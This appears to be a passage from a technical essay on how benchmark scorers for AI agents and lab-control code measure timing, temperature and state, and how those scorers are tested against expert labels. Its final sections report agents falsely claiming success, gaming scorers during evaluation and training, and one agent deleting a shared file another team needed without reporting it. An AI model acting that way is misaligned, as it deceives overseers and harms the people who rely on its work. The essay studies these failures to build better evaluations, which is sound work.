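Suppose that in the reference run a motor arrives at time 0, the detector waits for the vibration to die down and exposes from 5 to 10 seconds, and the motor moves on at 15 seconds. One program does everything 20% more slowly, with events at 0, 6, 12 and 18 seconds. Another has events at 0, 1, 10 and 15 seconds, so it starts the exposure while the sample is still shaking and exposes for nine seconds instead of five.

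| | Slow program | Rushed program |
|---|---|---|
| Event times (s) | 0, 6, 12, 18 | 0, 1, 10, 15 |
| *R²* | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Slope | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| Slope part | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Duration part | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Mean interval error | 20% | 53% |
| Interval part | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Timing score | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The rushed program gets the higher score, although its image is blurred and has nearly twice the intended exposure. Both programs pass all four limits of the strict check, but the slow program is exactly at the limit for slope. If the slow program were 21% slower than the reference instead of 20%, the strict check would reject it but still accept the rushed one.

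*R²* has the largest weight but does little to separate the two programs. Both sets of times can only go up, so the points always lie fairly close to some line. With four evenly spaced reference events, *R²* can't fall below 0.6 as long as the program's events are in the right order. Even a program that put the first three events at 0 and the last at 15 would get 0.6.

The slope and duration parts measure overall pace, so they also miss most of the error. The rushed program's first wait is four seconds too short and the next is four seconds too long, so its total duration is correct. Only the interval part is strongly affected, and its weight is just 0.2.

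The strict limit on intervals also has a weakness, because only waits that are too long can push the mean error above 100%. A skipped wait has an error of exactly 100%, and a shortened wait has a smaller error, so a program could shorten or skip every wait and stay within the limit.

The mistake lowers the score even less when the trace is longer. If the reference trace has 40 events, five seconds apart, and a program produces one of the middle events four seconds early, the timing score is still 0.99.

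The effect on the full score is smaller still, because timing makes up only a fifth of it. If every value matches and the task involves no heating, the slow program scores 0.95 and the rushed one 0.97. Even with a timing score of 0, such a program would score 0.80. By the rough bands that van der Vleuten and colleagues propose, bad timing alone can't make a program look like a failure.

A program can also lose marks for being efficient. GPT-5's zigzag scan took about 80 seconds from its first recorded change to its last, compared with 89 for the reference. That 10% difference lowers the duration part of its score to 0.60, though the task didn't require the scan to take 89 seconds.

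#### Timing only what matched

The misspelt alignment command described earlier got a perfect timing score because only one event matched. With two matched events, a line can always pass through both points exactly, so *R²* is 1 and the program gets 0.4 whatever its timing.

This inflates the scores of programs that do little of the task. When van der Vleuten and colleagues broke down the scores on complex tasks, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 had match rates below 50% but higher timing and temperature scores.

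One remedy is to multiply the timing score by the match rate before adding it to the full score. Suppose a program matches two entries out of ten with perfect timing. EnvTrace's formula gives it 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36, while the modified formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20. A report should also state how many events the timing score covers.

### A time window for each action

Checking each wait separately avoids the averaging problem. The scorer in *ARE* does this for actions that must happen a set time after their parent. It finds the parent in the agent's own run, measures the delay from there, and fails the run if the delay falls outside a tolerance window.

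Froger and colleagues give the window sizes for the Gaia2 benchmark. If the reference delay is Δ, the agent's delay must lie between

$$\Delta-5\text{ s}\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta+25\text{ s}.$$

In the task where the agent orders a cab if nobody replies within three minutes, the order can therefore come between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds after the messages. The 25-second allowance for lateness makes sense because a model needs time to respond. But the five-second allowance for earliness accepts an agent that orders at 2:55 and could miss a reply at 2:58.

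The scorer checks timing only when the reference delay is more than one second. Annotators therefore assign a two-second delay to an action that should happen "immediately", which in practice allows the agent up to 27 seconds.

These windows are much too wide for the detector example. With a reference delay of five seconds, they would accept any delay from 0 to 30 seconds, including the rushed program's one-second wait. If the window were one second either way, the rushed program would fail on its first two waits, and the slow program would barely pass on all three.

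The slow program passes because each window starts from the previous event. If the scorer measured every time from the start of the run, the program would be one, two and three seconds late, and would fail at the second event. Measuring from the previous event suits a procedure in which each step needs a certain wait after the one before, because one delay doesn't make every later step count as late. A common start is better for a task such as one in Gaia2 that asks for a message every 30 seconds. If each message were timed from the previous one, each could add up to 25 seconds of delay, and the series could drift by minutes without any message missing its window.

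A window can also have only one limit. A sample that must stop vibrating needs a minimum wait, though waiting longer may do no harm. If the sample dries out, it needs a maximum wait. The task's author has to decide which limit applies, because the reference trace shows only that the wait was five seconds.

#### How models did against the clock

Gaia2 has 160 scenarios that test timing, each designed to take no more than five minutes. Froger and colleagues kept the clock running while the model generated its response. The table compares the results with those for tasks that need a series of correct actions but no particular timing. All the models date from 2025.

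| Model | Ordinary action tasks (%) | Time-sensitive tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 7.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning on | 62.1 | 8.5 |

More reasoning made GPT-5 better at the ordinary tasks and worse at the time-sensitive ones. Froger and colleagues call this inverse scaling and attribute it to longer thinking. But Claude 4 Sonnet's time-sensitive score barely changed when reasoning was on.

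A low score in the last column doesn't by itself show that a model misjudged when to act. In the earlier test with one-second actions, GPT-5 with high reasoning solved about a third of these tasks once its thinking time no longer counted. The remaining failures must have other causes, including wrong actions as well as wrong timing.

The software around the model could also be responsible, because it allowed only one action at a time. The *ARE* paper says some scenarios need several actions within the same narrow window, which that software may not allow. Froger and colleagues therefore tried a version that let models make several calls at once. With it, GPT-5 with low reasoning took 207 seconds less on these tasks on average, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. The largest improvement among the four models and settings they tested was 1.5 percentage points, so the one-action limit explains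 little of the overall result.

### Gradual change

A motor position can be treated as a series of separate moves, but temperature changes continuously. Two programs can both end at 200°C after heating the sample in very different ways. EnvTrace therefore leaves temperature out of its strict comparison of state changes and compares the whole temperature record instead:

$$h=0.7\,e^{-M/15}+0.3\,e^{-F/15}.$$

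Here *M* is the average difference between the two records and *F* is the difference between their final temperatures, both in °C. The score is 1 if both are 0, 0.72 if both are 5°C, and 0.37 if both are 15°C. The strict check allows at most 5°C for each.

An average can hide a short but serious error. Suppose the reference holds a sample at 200°C for ten readings, and the sample breaks down above 220°C. A program that overshoots to 250°C for one reading and matches the other nine has an average difference of 5°C and no final difference. It scores 0.80 and passes the strict check, even though it destroyed the sample. A separate limit on the highest temperature would catch this.

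The opposite problem occurs when a program starts heating slightly late. Suppose the reference heats from 20°C to 200°C at 20°C a minute, and a program does the same but starts one minute later. If the scorer compares the temperatures at the same times over ten minutes, they differ by 18°C on average. The program scores 0.51 and fails the strict check, even if it also takes each image a minute later, at the right temperature.

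The result depends on how the scorer pairs the readings, which the formula doesn't specify. The documentation for van der Vleuten and colleagues' software includes an example of a custom temperature metric that pairs readings by position, first with first and second with second, and ignores their times. If the log has one entry per degree, that metric would give a perfect score to the late program and to a program that heated the sample at twice the right rate.

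Two correct programs can also heat the sample differently by design. Van der Vleuten and colleagues give the example of an instruction to measure every 20°C during a ramp to 200°C. One program sets the target to 200°C and measures each time the temperature passes a multiple of 20. Another sets the target to 20°C, waits, measures, then sets it to 40°C, and so on. The team counts both as correct and cites such cases as a reason for giving timing and temperature low weights.

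Low weights limit the penalty for harmful differences as well as harmless ones. For this task, it would be more direct to check that each measurement happens within, say, 1°C of its intended temperature. If the heating rate affects the material, the scorer should check the rate too.

### Tolerances in time and value

Engineers who test control systems dealt with late ramps and brief overshoots long before anyone used them to score code from language models. One definition, in use by 2014, gives a system two tolerances, *τ* for time and *ε* for value. Two records *x* and *y* are close if

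$$\text{for every time }t\text{ there is a time }s\text{ with}\quad |t-s|\le\tau\quad\text{and}\quad|x(t)-y(s)|\le\varepsilon,$$

and the same holds with *x* and *y* exchanged. In other words, whatever value one record has, the other must have nearly the same value at nearly the same time.

With *τ* = 60 seconds and *ε* = 2°C, the ramp that starts a minute late is close to the reference, because every temperature occurs exactly one minute later. The overshoot to 250°C is not close, because the reference never gets within 50°C of that value. The EnvTrace check gives the opposite result in both cases.

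The definition also ranks the two detector programs more sensibly. If the values match exactly, the slow program needs a *τ* of three seconds because its last event is three seconds late, while the rushed program needs four because its exposure starts four seconds early. But the difference is small, and a long scan that is 20% slow throughout would soon need a much larger *τ* than the rushed program. If steady slowness doesn't matter, a separate window for each wait is better.

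The score also depends on whether the scorer compares each device separately or all of them together. Suppose a program opens a shutter half a second before the motor arrives instead of half a second after. With *τ* = 1 second, the motor and shutter records are each close to the reference. But the combination "motor not there yet, shutter open" never occurs in the reference, so comparing the combined state rejects the program.

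#### Conditions with a clock

The shutter condition in linear temporal logic, introduced earlier, can say what must hold at every moment, but it has no way to say "for two minutes". *Signal temporal logic*, which dates from 2004, adds time limits and comparisons with measured values. Suppose a sample has to stay within 2°C of 200°C for two minutes before each image. If **H** means "at every moment in the past", counted back from now over the interval in its subscript, the condition is

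$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{exposure starts}\rightarrow\mathbf{H}_{[0,120]}\;|T-200|\le 2\big),$$

where *T* is the temperature and the interval is in seconds. A program that takes its image as soon as the stage reaches 200°C breaks the condition. One that heats the sample late but then waits the full two minutes meets it, and so does one that waits for ten. As with the shutter, a second condition has to require that an exposure takes place.

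Signal temporal logic can also measure by how much a program passes or fails. If the temperature fell to 197.5°C during the two minutes, it was 2.5°C below the target when only 2°C was allowed, so the program failed by 0.5°C. If the temperature stayed between 199°C and 201°C, the program passed with at least 1°C to spare. A program that passes by a small margin might fail on the next run.

The same checks can run on records from a simulator and from the real instrument. Hendriks, Verriet and Basten (2024) write in *Visualization, transformation, and analysis of execution traces with the eclipse TRACE4CPS trace tool* that models, prototypes and working systems can all produce execution traces. If a program meets the two-minute condition in the simulator but not on the beamline, the simulated stage probably heats up or settles too quickly.

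### Timing that varies from run to run

Timing can vary between runs of the same code. To measure this variation in EnvTrace's simulator, Van der Vleuten and colleagues scored reference code against itself, using the first reference for each task and running each test three times.

| Tasks | Full score (%) | Strict accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 98.1 | 89.4 |
| Complex | 99.8 | 100.0 |

On the simple tasks, about one in ten correct programs failed the strict check despite being identical to the reference. These false failures come from the scoring system rather than the code. If timing accounts for the whole loss of 1.9 points, identical programs averaged only about 0.9 on the timing score.

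The simple tasks probably have noisier scores because their traces are short and EnvTrace's timing limits are percentages. If two state changes are 1.0 second apart in one run and 1.3 seconds apart in the next, the duration differs by 30% and the program fails. In an 89-second scan, the same 0.3-second difference is about 0.3%.

Short waits within a longer trace cause a similar problem. In an example from the software's documentation, the reference starts an exposure 0.10 seconds after a move and ends it one second later. The other program starts it after 0.12 seconds and exposes for 0.96 seconds. The 0.02-second difference in the wait counts as a 20% error, while the 0.04-second difference in the exposure counts as only 4%. A minimum tolerance in seconds, like the absolute tolerance for values near zero, would stop tiny delays from dominating the score.

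Noise can also lower the timing score about as much as a real error does. For the map scan where GPT-4o called a different function and all 94 state changes matched, the timing score was 0.872, which van der Vleuten and colleagues attribute to variation in the simulator. The rushed detector program would get 0.85, so the two scores alone would not show which program had ruined an image.

#### Models that beat the baseline

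Van der Vleuten and colleagues describe the self-comparison as an approximate upper bound on the scores a model could achieve. Yet 18 of the 31 models and variants had a strict accuracy above 89.4% on the simple tasks, and the best reached 97.4%.

The paper doesn't explain this, but one possible explanation is the cache of stored traces. A model that writes exactly the same code as a reference may get the reference's own trace, with identical times. This would affect many results, since the better models matched a reference word for word on most of the simple tasks. The self-comparison, by contrast, ran the code again each time to measure the variation.

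The other feature is that a model's program gets the best result from comparisons with up to four references. A program that fails against one reference because of a small delay may therefore still pass against another with the same effects. The self-comparison used only one reference. Both explanations are inferences, and running the models' programs again without the cache would test the first.

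If the cache is responsible, it also makes comparisons between models less fair. Code that copies the reference's style avoids the timing noise, while equivalent code written differently has to run in the simulator and may fail by chance. A difference of a few percentage points in strict accuracy could then partly reflect how similar the code looks to the reference, which a behavioural scorer is supposed to ignore.

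Instructions can be vague about timing as well. Van der Vleuten and colleagues found that people disagree about whether an interval between measurements includes the measurement itself. If someone asks for ten one-second exposures at ten-second intervals, one program may start an exposure every 10 seconds, while another waits 10 seconds after each exposure ends and so starts one every 11. Scoring the second program against the first gives a timing score of about 0.89, even though both readings are reasonable. The instruction should specify which reading is meant, or the scorer should accept both.

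For the rest, the builder can run each reference several times without the cache and measure how much each wait varies. The tolerance should be wider than that variation and narrower than the smallest error that would spoil the measurement. If the detector's five-second wait varies by 0.3 seconds, and the image blurs when the wait is under four seconds, a tolerance of half a second would work. If the wait varied by two seconds, no tolerance would work, and the simulator would need a controlled clock to score this task.

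## Testing the scorer itself

A scorer is a program too, and it can be wrong in both directions. One quick test is to score reference code against itself. This can reveal false failures but not false passes, because every program in the test is correct. A fuller test has five steps:

1. Alter reference runs in ways that clearly keep or break their correctness, and check that the verdicts change only when they should.
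2. Have people label a sample of real runs as successes or failures, without seeing the scorer's verdicts.
3. Compare the verdicts with the labels.
4. Repeat the evaluation to see how much the scores vary.
5. Read the runs on which the scorer and the people disagree. The mistake may be in the scorer, the reference, the instruction or the label.

### Altering reference runs

The first step needs no model and no labelling. Take the twelve-point map scan, whose reference trace has 38 entries, and suppose the instruction doesn't say where the sample should end up. These are four altered versions, with the match rates that EnvTrace's alignment would give them:

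| Change to the reference run | Still correct? | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the starting point after the scan | yes | 0.950 |
| Pass through 0 on the way from 0.15 to 0.3 | yes | 0.949 |
| Make one vertical move to 2.0 instead of 0.2 | no | 0.974 |
| Leave out the last exposure | no | 0.947 |

The run that goes to 2.0 mm misses a point on the map but has a higher match rate than both correct runs, so no cut-off on the match rate can accept those two and reject it. The earlier rule, which requires one measurement at each of the twelve points in any order, classifies all four runs correctly.

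*ARE* first tests its scorer by changing the annotated actions in ways known to either preserve or break a valid solution, then checking the scorer's verdict. This makes it quick to try out new versions of the scorer. But *ARE* notes that such tests catch only the mistakes somebody anticipated, and that the altered actions may look quite unlike anything a real agent does.

Software engineers use the same idea, called *mutation testing*, to judge a set of tests. They plant small faults in a correct program and count how many the tests catch.

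### Weak tests

Tests that miss planted faults will also miss real ones. EvalPlus, the 2023 project that produced HumanEval+, tested ordinary functions on extra inputs. These inputs lowered the measured pass rates of some models by more than a quarter and exposed mistakes in some of HumanEval's own reference solutions. Allamanis and Yin later searched for inputs on which accepted programs differ from the reference, and their results also suggest that tests miss real faults.

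Tests can also give wrong results for larger programs. SWE-bench takes its tests from the change a project's developers made to fix a bug. Those tests check the behaviour the developers had in mind, so a different fix can pass while breaking something no test covers. A correct fix can also fail if a test depends on a detail of the original fix.

Tests for code that changes a lasting state are often weak because they omit a condition or start from a state in which the fault has no effect. If the task is to move a motor to position 10, the faulty call `motor.move_by(10)` passes every test that starts the motor at 0, so more tests from that position wouldn't help. It's more useful to plant that fault and add starting states until the scorer catches it.

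### Comparing verdicts with people's labels

To find mistakes that nobody had anticipated, the Meta team used the 450 labelled runs mentioned earlier, in which agents with various models worked on Gaia2 tasks. The team gave the same runs to *ARE*'s scorer and to a language model that judged each whole run alone. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the language model in both cases.

The results need three measures. *Agreement* is the share of verdicts that match the labels. *Precision* is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, so false passes lower it. *Recall* is the share of successful runs that the scorer accepted, so false failures lower it. The team published only these rates, but they fit the approximate counts in the first four rows of this table:

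| | Language-model judge alone | *ARE*'s scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 115 | 132 |
| Failures accepted (false passes) | 102 | 1 |
| Successes rejected (false failures) | 24 | 7 |
| Failures rejected | 209 | 310 |
| Agreement | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Agreement alone makes the judge look better than it is. Only about 31% of the runs succeeded, so a scorer that rejected everything would agree with people 69% of the time. The judge's 72% is only about three points higher, and its verdicts would have put the agents' success rate at 48%. Reports of agreement should therefore include the highest agreement possible from giving every run the same verdict.

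Precision also depends on how often the agents succeed. If *s* is the share of runs that succeed, *r* the recall and *f* the share of failed runs that the scorer accepts, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,r}{s\,r+(1-s)\,f}.$$

On the 450 runs, *f* was about 0.33 for the judge and 0.004 for *ARE*'s scorer. If both kept those rates on harder tasks, where only 5% of runs succeed, the judge's precision would fall from 0.53 to 0.12, and nearly nine out of ten runs it accepted would be failures. *ARE*'s scorer would still have a precision of around 0.9. A scorer that works well on easy tasks may therefore be useless on hard ones, even if its error rates stay the same.

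If a scorer makes no false passes in *n* accepted runs, the true rate of false passes among accepted runs could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes around 300 accepted runs with no false passes.

Replacing the language model inside the scorer also changes the results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Llama, precision stayed high at 0.98, but recall fell from 0.95 to 0.89, which means the scorer rejected about twice as many correct runs. This may be because the team had tuned its prompts for Llama. The labelled runs are worth keeping to test each new version of the scorer.

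### An audit of four benchmarks

Most people who use a benchmark rely on a scorer that somebody else wrote. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) audited the scorers of four benchmarks for agents that use tools: *BFCL v4*, *τ²-bench* (the successor to τ-bench), *MCP-Atlas* and *LiveMCPBench*. The last two offer agents a large choice of tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software.

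Three experts read complete runs, including the tool calls, their results and the state changes, and resolved their differences with each other. Their agreed verdict differed from the official one on 92 of 496 runs.

| Benchmark | What the scorer uses | Runs | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Final database, checks on messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
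| BFCL v4 | Syntax trees, simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Total | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The lowest and highest rates fit the idea that checking state is more reliable than asking a language model, but the middle two don't. BFCL compares calls and states by fixed rules, yet it did worse than MCP-Atlas.

BFCL's state comparison is too strict. In a set of 50 multi-turn conversations, the official scorer failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the final state differed from the reference's. Some of those agents had left out a required action. In other cases, the difference was a punctuation mark or a field irrelevant to the task, or the scorer had stopped the run before the agent could correct a mistake. All of these get the same error label, so a developer who only counts labels can't tell whether the agent or the scorer was at fault.

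#### The wrong total

The audit's main example from τ²-bench is a false failure. A user wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what the *other* upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent answers $708. The database ends up correct and all five expected actions match. The scorer still fails the run because it requires the agent's final message to contain "1628", a total that includes flights the user is cancelling.

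The check for a piece of text worked as intended, but the expected answer was wrong, so altering reference runs wouldn't have exposed the error. An expert had to read the request and add up the prices to find it.

#### An agent that did nothing

Of the 11 disagreements on τ²-bench, eight were false failures and three were false passes. In one false pass, a customer wants to send back two orders, but the agent hands the conversation over to a human and never calls the tool for returns. The scorer passes the run because the database is unchanged, as it is in the reference, and no other check requires a return.

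This is the same empty-program problem as in the smart-home benchmark. But the reference presumably specifies no change for a reason, and if the shop's policy forbids the return, transferring the user could be right. The paper doesn't discuss the policy, so the verdict depends on how the experts read it. Checking the agent's reason for the transfer would settle more than checking the database.

#### How far the audit's figures go

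The team tested each benchmark with only one model, Kimi K2.6 for τ²-bench and MiniMax M2.7 for the rest. A model with a different style might trigger more or fewer of the same faults. The samples are also small, so although the measured rate for τ²-bench was 9.8%, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 17%. The paper labels this part of the audit "Retail", but flight reservations belong to the benchmark's airline tasks, so it isn't clear which tasks the 9.8% covers.

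The experts' labels can be wrong as well. Labeling took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run. If all three experts read every run, each spent less than four minutes on it on average. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed before resolving their differences, which would show how many of these cases have a clear answer.

### Repeating the evaluation

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

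The total on LiveMCPBench varies as much as if the model passed and failed tasks almost at random. If the model had an independent 69.4% chance of passing each task, the standard deviation of the total would be 4.7 points. It would be much lower on a stable benchmark, where a model nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others.

Some of this variation comes from the agent, which acts differently each time. The rest comes from the scorer, which has a language model write the criteria for a task and then has one judge the run against them. Two identical runs can therefore be scored on different criteria. An evaluator can isolate the scorer's variation by storing one set of runs and scoring it repeatedly. The team hasn't done this, so its 18.9-point spread combines variation from the agent and the scorer.

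A comparison of two models should allow for this noise. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points per score, the difference between two models run once each has a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so even a gap of 15 points could be due to chance. Measuring the gap to within about four points would take 15 runs of each model.

Fixed criteria would remove one source of variation, and less random judging would reduce another. Froger and colleagues use prewritten guidelines for each tool and run their judge model at temperature 0, so it always chooses the most likely next word.

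### Tool-Veritas

Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark, *Tool-Veritas*, in response to these faults. After each turn, ordinary code checks facts about the state, such as whether a file exists or a calendar has a new event. A language model judges only what code can't easily check, such as whether the agent's confirmation is adequate, and its judgment can't override a failed check. If a tool call returns an error, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it, and the scorer records these repairs separately from first-time successes.

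Experts reviewed 420 runs, 70 for each of six models, and agreed with the scorer on 401 of them, or 95.5%. In the other 19, the scorer marked a correct run as a failure.

| Model | Accepted by the scorer (of 70) | Accepted by experts (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 41 |

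Errors in one direction can still distort a comparison if they affect some models more than others. The experts rated MiniMax M3 as highly as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the scorer put MiniMax M3 four tasks behind. The experts also saw no difference between GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-4o mini, which the scorer separated by up to four tasks.

The 95.5% agreement isn't directly comparable with the 80% to 90% on BFCL and τ²-bench, because Vaghasiya and colleagues used different tasks and models. They say their results support the design of the scorer rather than a ranking of benchmarks. The tasks were also easier, and the experts accepted 87% of the runs, so a scorer that accepted everything would have reached 87% agreement. The language model had little effect on the scores, since it rejected only two of the 348 runs that had passed the state checks. A controlled comparison would apply several scorers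 to the same stored runs, as the Meta team did.

When the code controls an instrument, a scorer that is sometimes too strict is usually better than one that is sometimes too lenient, because a scientist can look at a rejected program and run it anyway. But in evaluation, nobody looks at each program and the score goes straight into a table, so correct programs that the scorer rejects are counted as failures.

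### Agents that report success wrongly

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often an agent's own account of a run is false. Such accounts are tempting to use as labels because they take no extra work to collect. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

Advani collected 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench by models from eight families. The benchmark had marked 1,730 of them as failures. A text search sorted the closing messages of those runs into claims of success, admissions of failure and unclear cases, and a manual check of 200 messages agreed with the search 91.5% of the time. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of the failed runs ended with a claim of success. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated user can also check and change the state,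 3% did. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but the low rate comes from only one set of tasks, so other explanations are possible.

On AppWorld, agents can report "success" or "fail" through a dedicated field, so no text search is needed. Agents reported "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a report. That figure covers only the two agent designs that ever report "fail", and it excludes the 3,120 runs that stopped without a report.

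#### Judges that believe the agent

Advani then tested whether language models could spot the false claims, using AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a random false claim a higher suspicion score than a random true one. The best result from five judge models and five sets of instructions was 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and giving a judge the full task specification didn't improve on it. When the judges compared false claims with honest admissions of failure, they tended to rate the honest runs as less successful, although both had failed.

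A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.83 on tasks that it hadn't seen in training. Advani reviewed the 10% of runs that each method ranked as most suspicious. The classifier's selection contained 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the runs that the classifier flagged were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.69 when it moved between airline and retail tasks. The classifier may help an operator who has only transcripts, but a scorer with access to the database can check for the refund directly.

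These figures are reliable only if τ²-bench's verdicts are right, which the audit gives some reason to doubt. It found eight false failures in 112 runs, or about 7%. In Advani's retail data, the benchmark marked 22% of runs as failures. If 7% of all runs in that data were successes wrongly marked as failures, they would make up about a third of the recorded failures. An agent that did the task will normally say so, so most of these runs would be counted as false claims of success. A judge that believed the agent would be right but would be scored as wrong. The audit's sample is too small to correct Advani's figures, but it suggests that the true rate of false claims on τ²-bench is lower than 45% and that the judges are somewhat more accurate than their scores indicate.

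A judge model can also be misled about how an agent found its answer. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a run in which two judge models scored an answer 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never opened the document the answer depended on. Flynt's scorer, which checks the recorded searches and documents against rules for each task, gave the run 0. This is a single case, and the 0 depends on Flynt's choice of rules. But anyone can confirm from the log, without making a judgement, that the agent hadn't opened the document.

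Language models do much better with a narrower question, as in *ARE*'s soft checks, where the model doesn't have to work out from a long transcript whether anything happened.

### Human judgement in EnvTrace

EnvTrace has more human input than most scorers, but it lacks the test that the Meta team ran. Van der Vleuten and colleagues mention cross-validation against human judgement in their introduction, and two later parts of the paper relate to it.

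One test of the scorer uses programs that the two beamline scientists wrote for the 20 complex tasks. Their programs scored 93.5 and 84.6, but the strict check rejected nine of one scientist's programs and 12 of the other's, even though both had debugged their code in the simulator. If all these programs did the task, the strict check wrongly fails about half of correct programs on complex tasks. If some contained real mistakes, the rate is lower. Van der Vleuten and colleagues list typos and bugs among the reasons for the rejections, along with different readings of the request and valid differences in procedure. They expect carefully debugged human code to score perfectly against a complete set of references, but they haven't tested this.

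The other part is the set of score bands described earlier, which the team based on a review of traces. The bands leave out scores from 60 to 70, and GPT-5's valid zigzag scan scored 65.4. The main text doesn't state how many traces the team reviewed or how often the bands match the reviewers' verdicts, so readers can't tell how many programs in the top band, above 90, are wrong, or how many in the failing band, below 60, are right.

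This gap also affects the comparison between people and models. Claude Sonnet 4's score of 90.7 is between the two scientists' scores, and the team describes the best models as approaching human performance. But if the scientists lost points mainly to false failures and a model lost them to real mistakes, similar scores would hide a large difference in quality.

For the missing test, a third scientist could review the 21 rejected human programs in about four hours, at the audit's rate of 11 minutes each. Reviewing a larger sample of perhaps 300 model programs, with extra ones scoring between 60 and 90, would take about 55 hours and give the precision and recall of any cut-off on the score. Researchers could also use the same labels to test CodeBLEU and edit distance without taking EnvTrace's own score as the standard.

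### Agents that exploit the scorer

A faulty scorer causes more trouble when an agent exploits the fault. An agent *cheats* if it gets a good score in a way that the task's author didn't intend or had forbidden.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, lists how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. For each model, it gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios are set in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

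| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The definition includes more than deceiving a scorer. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A scorer that measured only free space would pass the run, while one that compared everything that changed would catch the deletion. The rates are therefore not a direct estimate of false passes, which also depend on how good the scorer is.

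The same scorer may have very different false-pass rates for different models. If a benchmark can't detect cheating, the comparison favours the models that cheat most.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how cheating affected the scores of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the normal instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without the runs that involved cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Adding increasingly strict instructions not to cheat reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after being told not to. Earlier audits of the same kind of task found far lower rates, and one found cheating in only 0.3% of logs. The study checked each of its 1,518 runs individually, which may have uncovered cases that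 those audits missed, but the models also differed.

#### Training against a scorer

Training makes the problem worse because it rewards whatever the scorer accepts. Agents in training learned to get bad runs past an early version of *ARE*'s scorer in search tasks, where the only write is the agent's final message to the user. The verdict therefore depended almost entirely on the language model, which accepted messages with no useful content. The Meta team says the general check it added stopped the exploit.

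A precision of 0.99 on labelled runs therefore doesn't guarantee the same precision for an agent trained against the scorer. The 450 runs came from agents working on benchmark tasks, and training can move an agent towards the kind of run that the sample didn't contain. Anyone training with a scorer should periodically have people label a fresh sample of the runs it accepts. If the score rises while precision falls, the agent is getting better at satisfying the scorer, not at the task.

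Reading accepted runs is also the simplest protection in ordinary evaluation, where developers tend to investigate failures and leave passes alone. If there are too many to read, a language model can search them for cheating, but then the model needs testing too. The UK government's AI Security Institute used such a monitor for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it misses. They treat the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.
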